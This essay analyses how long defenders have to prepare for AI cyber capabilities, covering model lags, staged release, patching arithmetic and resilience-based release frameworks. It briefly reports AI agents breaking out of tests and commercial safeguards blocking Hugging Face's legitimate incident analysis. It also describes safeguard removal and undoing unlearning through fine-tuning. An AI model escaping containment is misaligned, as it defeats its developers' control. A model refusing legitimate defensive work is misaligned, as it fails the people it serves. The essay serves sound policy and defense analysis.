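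It's often hard to say when the window for preparing defenses opens. People who follow the trend in capabilities may see a danger coming before anyone has built a model that poses it. Or the first warning may be the first attack, as it was for Hugging Face in July 2026, leaving the company no time to prepare.

The time defenders have to prepare has no sharp end, because attackers don't all get a capability at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power to run and expertise to alter, so well-resourced groups can misuse them first. But once a professional team has removed the safeguards and published the modified model, ordinary users can download it.

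Closed models can also shorten the window. If a developer announces a new model and sells access to it the same day, the window lasts only until somebody gets around the safeguards. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list paid access to closed models, along with open weights, among the reasons the public is at most a few months behind the frontier.

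### Organizations are slow, and attackers don't have to be

The forecast that AI will diffuse slowly is reassuring about jobs. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in 18 months, but in 2026 California's housing crisis was as bad as ever. Narayanan's explanation is that many things have to go right before a gain in capability affects the economy.

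Most of those things also have to happen before a defense works. A hospital that takes years to reorganize its appointments around AI will probably take years to replace its old computers too, because both changes are slowed by a fixed budget, busy staff, and the fear of breaking something that patients need. A criminal who needs only a laptop and an account doesn't face these delays.

The asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. Large ransomware groups are organizations that must manage staff and launder money. Some defenses spread without anyone deciding to adopt them, as when a phone installs a security update overnight. The asymmetry is worst where thousands of organizations must each act on their own.

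Daily Maverick's *The economics of hacking no longer favour security systems* (2026) gives the example of a controller in a hospital basement that runs the air conditioning and alarms. It has been on the open internet for 15 years, and nobody has changed its default password or updated its software since before the iPhone came out. It has survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. The column is by a former chief technology officer who says he learned to build a system of AI agents in weeks. He expects others to use such agents against every neglected machine they can reach.

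This opinion column gives no count of such attacks. If it's right, the hospital's problem began 15 years ago, and the machine stayed safe only by luck, which a new AI model takes away. Faster patching may not help, because the manufacturer may no longer write patches for the machine. The hospital could disconnect the controller in an afternoon if someone remembered it was there.

### How fast each side is moving

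Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The best regular data on defenders come from the Census Bureau's survey of whether American firms use AI, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August.

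| What is changing | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, overall | About 4 months behind the frontier | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months behind | AISI |
| Length of cyber task that frontier models can complete | Doubling every 4.7 months, by the February 2026 estimate | AISI |
| American firms that use AI | From about 18% to 22% in eight months | Census Bureau |

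The lag used to be longer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The old and new figures may not be strictly comparable, and the lag doesn't always shrink steadily. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, narrowed it in early 2025, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. Still, 80,000 Hours' estimate of six and a half months for Chinese models is in the same range, so it seems safe to plan for a lag of months rather than years.

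A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. If the length of task that frontier models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the frontier model can, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. That gap gives defenders who have the frontier model a real advantage, but it doesn't help much if the target is a controller with a default password, because a weaker model can break into that too.

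Capabilities can also increase suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match Astra between January and April 2027. The standards in the hospital security bill that the Senate passed in October would not have taken effect until about the end of 2029, more than two and a half years after that. The open-weight projection could easily be off by some months, but it would have to be off by years for the standards to take effect first.

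The Census figures on firms' use of AI don't measure how well firms defend themselves. They count a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but not one that patches everything within a day without AI. Use rose by four percentage points in eight months, which looks slow beside AISI's trend, which implies that the tasks frontier models can complete become more than three times as long over the same length of time. The time organizations take to fix a known weakness is more relevant, and rough figures for it range from a month to most of a year.

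### An example with invented speeds

Suppose a developer announces a model that can exploit a certain flaw, and the patch comes out the same day. Organizations then patch half of the remaining systems in every period of *H* days. If the window lasts *W* days, the share of systems still exposed when it closes is

2^(−*W*/*H*).

Four months is about 120 days and seven months about 210, so AISI's range for cyber tasks gives these results:

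| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 120 days | Still exposed after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | 9% |
| 180 days | 63% | 45% |

The slower group is vulnerable in either case. Even the faster group isn't safe, because 9% of 5,000 hospitals is 450, which leaves a criminal seeking a ransom plenty of targets.

The exposed share depends only on the ratio of *W* to *H*. If the slower group has a 120-day window, doubling it to 240 days would reduce the exposed share from 63% to 40%, as would halving the repair time to 90 days. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer either restriction, which lengthens the window, or resilience, which shortens the repair time.

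Holding back a model gives defenders more time to prepare, but someone has to secure that delay again for every new model. A hospital that has learned to patch quickly will probably be quick next time too, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. However, a developer can hold back a model tomorrow, and nobody can make 5,000 hospitals patch twice as fast by then.

The formula is optimistic in at least two ways. It assumes that repairs start at once. If the supplier takes 60 days to produce a patch, the faster group has only 60 of the 120 days to install it, and half of its systems are exposed at the end instead of a quarter. The formula also assumes that somebody will eventually fix every system. If 10% of the machines are like the controller in the basement and never get a patch, the faster group has about 33% exposed after 120 days and 18% after 210, and the share never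 falls below 10% however long the window is.

Other defenses take different amounts of time. A handful of DNA suppliers can update their screening software before a danger becomes public, but COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months, and nobody could start on them until the virus appeared. A four-month window may be plenty for a software update but far too short for a new vaccine.

### Giving defenders a head start

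Staged release means giving a new capability to selected defenders before the public. Companies that write important software use the model to search their own code for vulnerabilities and send out patches, which their customers install. The developer then makes the model more widely available. The delay helps only if customers install the patches, and it helps most when the people with early access can protect many others.

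Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to help defenses keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, as a restricted preview for selected partners (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). Anthropic said that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The company did not plan to release the model generally.

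By June 12, a little over nine weeks later, Anthropic already had customers for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If open-weight models lagged the frontier by AISI's figure of four to seven months, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026.

Judging whether Glasswing worked would require knowing how many serious flaws the partners fixed and how many customers installed the patches. A long list of discovered flaws wouldn't be enough, because attackers could use it too if it leaked before the flaws were fixed.

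OpenAI gave different users of GPT-6 Astra different capabilities. It began the rollout on September 3, 2026, with a limited set of organizations, and planned to open the model to paying customers within days. Their version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a program called Daybreak. A limit like this can last longer than a delayed launch, because ordinary customers have a model they can use and less reason to complain. But it protects people only as long as the safeguards hold and no competitor offers the same abilities without them. Whether the limit helped depends, again, on what the testers managed to repair, not on how many testers there were.

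Even an open-weight developer can release a model in stages, though only once for each model. The framework by Tse and colleagues describes how Z.AI, a Chinese developer, did this with GLM-5.3. Citing the danger of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly its own account. Still, the release shows that a company can favor open models and accept a delay.

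### Does the delay buy anything useful?

Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on access can give defenders a few months at most. That may be true, but how much a few months helps depends on the defenders. In the example above, 60 extra days on top of 120 would reduce the exposed share from 25% to 12.5% in the faster group, and from 63% to 50% in the slower one. The delay would protect about the same number of systems in each group, so it helps even slow organizations, though most of their exposed systems would remain exposed.

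A delay can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack, its staff first tried to analyze the logs with frontier models from commercial providers, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company says the analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

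*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this a clear example of how open models make cyber defense easier. It also accuses the makers of closed models of lobbying to hinder their open competitors.

Hugging Face hosts open models for a living, so it isn't a neutral witness, but its account is specific and believable. It shows that a safeguard which treats every user alike can fail a defender in the middle of an emergency. It doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. If the providers had already approved Hugging Face's security team for this kind of work, the safeguards need not have got in the way. The trouble with approving people in advance is that nobody knows who will be attacked next, and a small school is unlikely to be on the list. (It is also unlikely to have the machines to run GLM-5.2.)

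Limits on a model may also fail to delay the ability to attack. Riegler and colleagues consider such limits necessary but not sufficient, because that ability comes from a whole system, including the software that surrounds and directs the model. They built a pipeline around a tiny model with 1.2 billion parameters, and it found all nine flaws that they had planted in a test program. When they removed the hand-made components, the same model found none by the stricter measure and two by a looser one. Finding planted flaws in a test program is very different from attacking a hospital network. But the result suggests that attackers with good tools may not have to wait for an open-weight model to match the frontier. If so, defenders have less time than the lag between open-weight and frontier models implies.

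The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell what a restriction has achieved. As Anthropic understood it, the worrying method was essentially to ask a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them without any trick. It had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was right, the 18 days of restriction achieved almost nothing. The government lifted the order after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to accept conditions, including reporting malicious activity. Riegler and colleagues point out that throughout the dispute there was no shared way to measure how much the method added to what people could already do.

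Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have begun work on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a way around a model's safeguards from 0 to 4, according to how much capability it adds, how widely that capability applies, and how easy the method is to find and turn into a weapon. A method scores zero if a publicly available tool would give an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. The scale is an early draft, and a company that stands to lose customers is helping to write it. But governments could apply the same principle to delays by holding back only the capabilities that attackers can't already get.

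The hardest problem is probably that developers don't all hold back the same capabilities. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If three developers hold back a capability for six months and a fourth publishes it after one, defenders have only one month to prepare. Özcan and colleagues want developers to adopt a tiered approach, opening a model further only as they demonstrate that it is safe, and governments to invest in preparedness. They also warn against waiting for clear evidence of harm, because by then the weights can't be recalled.

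### What staged release concedes

A staged release restricts who can use a capable model and when. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without much inconsistency as long as the restriction is voluntary, short and meant to help defenders.

If a head start is valuable, and one careless developer can ruin it for everyone, there is a good argument for making every developer observe it. That would require a government rule about when companies may release their models, which looks a lot like the licensing that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The AI Futures Project would presumably welcome such a rule, since it thinks governments should be able to slow the frontier companies down. In the European Union, much of the legal power already exists. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate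 them and, if necessary, restrict their availability.

To keep a compulsory delay from becoming a permanent license, a rule could require 90 days of access for defenders and then expire automatically. A government that wanted longer would have to justify it again. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry that officials would keep extending it, and their account of the history of encryption controls gives them some reason to. The limit would also have to apply to developers in other countries, or at least enough of them, and a hospital with no technicians would get the same 90 days to prepare as a bank.

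Supporters of restriction should also concede that a limit is worth little if it lasts only until open-weight models catch up and nobody pays for repairs in the meantime.

### Letting resilience decide when to release

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious framework, in which the threshold for releasing an open-weight model would depend partly on how well society could cope with the model. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI.

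They consider four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what rules people will run the model
- the threat source, such as criminals, careless users or flaws in the model itself
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible
- societal resilience.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable two years later if DNA suppliers start screening their orders or companies learn to patch software faster.

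| Zone | Risk after safeguards | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with strong precautions | Release in stages, or give access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

An open-weight model has to meet a stricter standard than a closed one with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues judge it by the worst that a well-resourced group could make it do after further training, because most safeguards don't survive that training. In one case, researchers needed as few as ten unrelated training examples to undo methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems to be a more lasting safeguard, although the model can still use dangerous information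 that somebody gives it later.

The proposal has several advantages. It makes restriction and resilience parts of one decision, and it gives developers who want to publish their weights a reason to care about other people's defenses. It also sensibly places the burden of proof on developers, who have to wait if they can't show that society is ready.

The weak point is measuring resilience. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgment and give no formula. Gandhi and colleagues, who tried to assess Australia's resilience, couldn't find a baseline for what would be adequate. Without a clear standard, a developer that wants to release a model, as Z.AI does, can probably persuade itself that society is resilient enough. The framework is also only guidance.

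It's also unclear whose resilience should count, because anyone in the world can download an open model's weights. Suppose a developer may publish a model once 80% of vulnerable systems have the patch. At the hypothetical patching speeds used earlier, the faster group would reach 80% in about 139 days and the slower group in about 418. Publishing at 139 days would leave more than half of the slower group's systems exposed. Waiting until the slower group reaches 80% would delay the model for everyone else by another nine months, and a competitor may publish something similar first.

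Resilience can also decline after a release, for instance if a government stops funding its hospitals' security. A developer can use the threshold to decide when to release a model, but can't take a published model back. Tse and colleagues admit that if the model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only the rest of society can respond.

Open models may help defenders, who can run and adapt them on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. Tse and colleagues think this lowers the overall risk only if defenses spread faster than open-weight capabilities improve and reach attackers. The threshold therefore depends on a forecast of the race between defenders and attackers that it is meant to manage.

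The framework doesn't treat loss of control as a special risk of open-weight release, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows openness makes it worse. People who hold the superintelligence view would find this hard to accept, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of several tests, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay reconsidering their theory. They acknowledged that they had been wrong about company precautions, dangers during development, and the speed of progress in a single field. Correcting each error leaves less time to adapt than their original theory suggested.

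The last error concerns jaggedness, Kapoor and Narayanan's term for AI being very good at one thing and poor at another. Because of it, average progress across the economy is a poor guide to when a specific danger will arrive. The forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy covers thousands of different tasks, most of which AI can't yet do reliably, but an attacker needs only one of them. Kapoor and Narayanan now call cyberoffense an urgent risk because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously. An agent can attack a computer without a laboratory or the cooperation of an office full of people.

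The agenda's neglect of development and testing matters because the time for preparing defenses normally runs from the first warning to a model's wide availability. An agent that escapes from a test can do harm before its developer has announced the model. Staged release can't prevent this because the model hasn't been released, so the developer's own controls have to work from the beginning.

The error about precautions is the most awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Their 2025 essay held that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, but OpenAI didn't adequately use the methods that already existed, so a defense can evidently be well understood and still be absent when it's needed. They propose setting standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They see this as a key way to "pace the frontier", the phrase Amodei used when he called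 for slower development, and hope it would end the companies' habit of moving fast and breaking things.

Supporting a standard that a company must meet before it trains or tests its next model brings the "AI as normal technology" position a little closer to that of its critics. In practice, such a standard would slow frontier development, at least at careless companies, and so give everyone else more time to prepare defenses. It differs from nonproliferation because it limits how companies work rather than who may have a model.

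They think other parts of the theory have held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, the claim that AI's dangerous behavior becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. If the hypothesis is right, the window for building defenses tends to open early, and their program depends on that.

The Zero Energy results, which AISI published three months later, complicate this a bit. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the next major model succeeded every time, so the test would have given defenders little warning of the change. This suggests that defenders may get only one model generation of warning for a particular ability. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about harm in the world rather than scores on a simulated network, and earlier models had improved steadily on easier networks.

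Defenders also have to act on an early warning. American agencies published advice for AI developers only about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, grants and technicians.

Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control of AI agents can keep up with their capabilities if companies and governments make the right investments. They want similar investment in defenses against other specific dangers, including biological weapons and military AI, which the 2025 essay left out.
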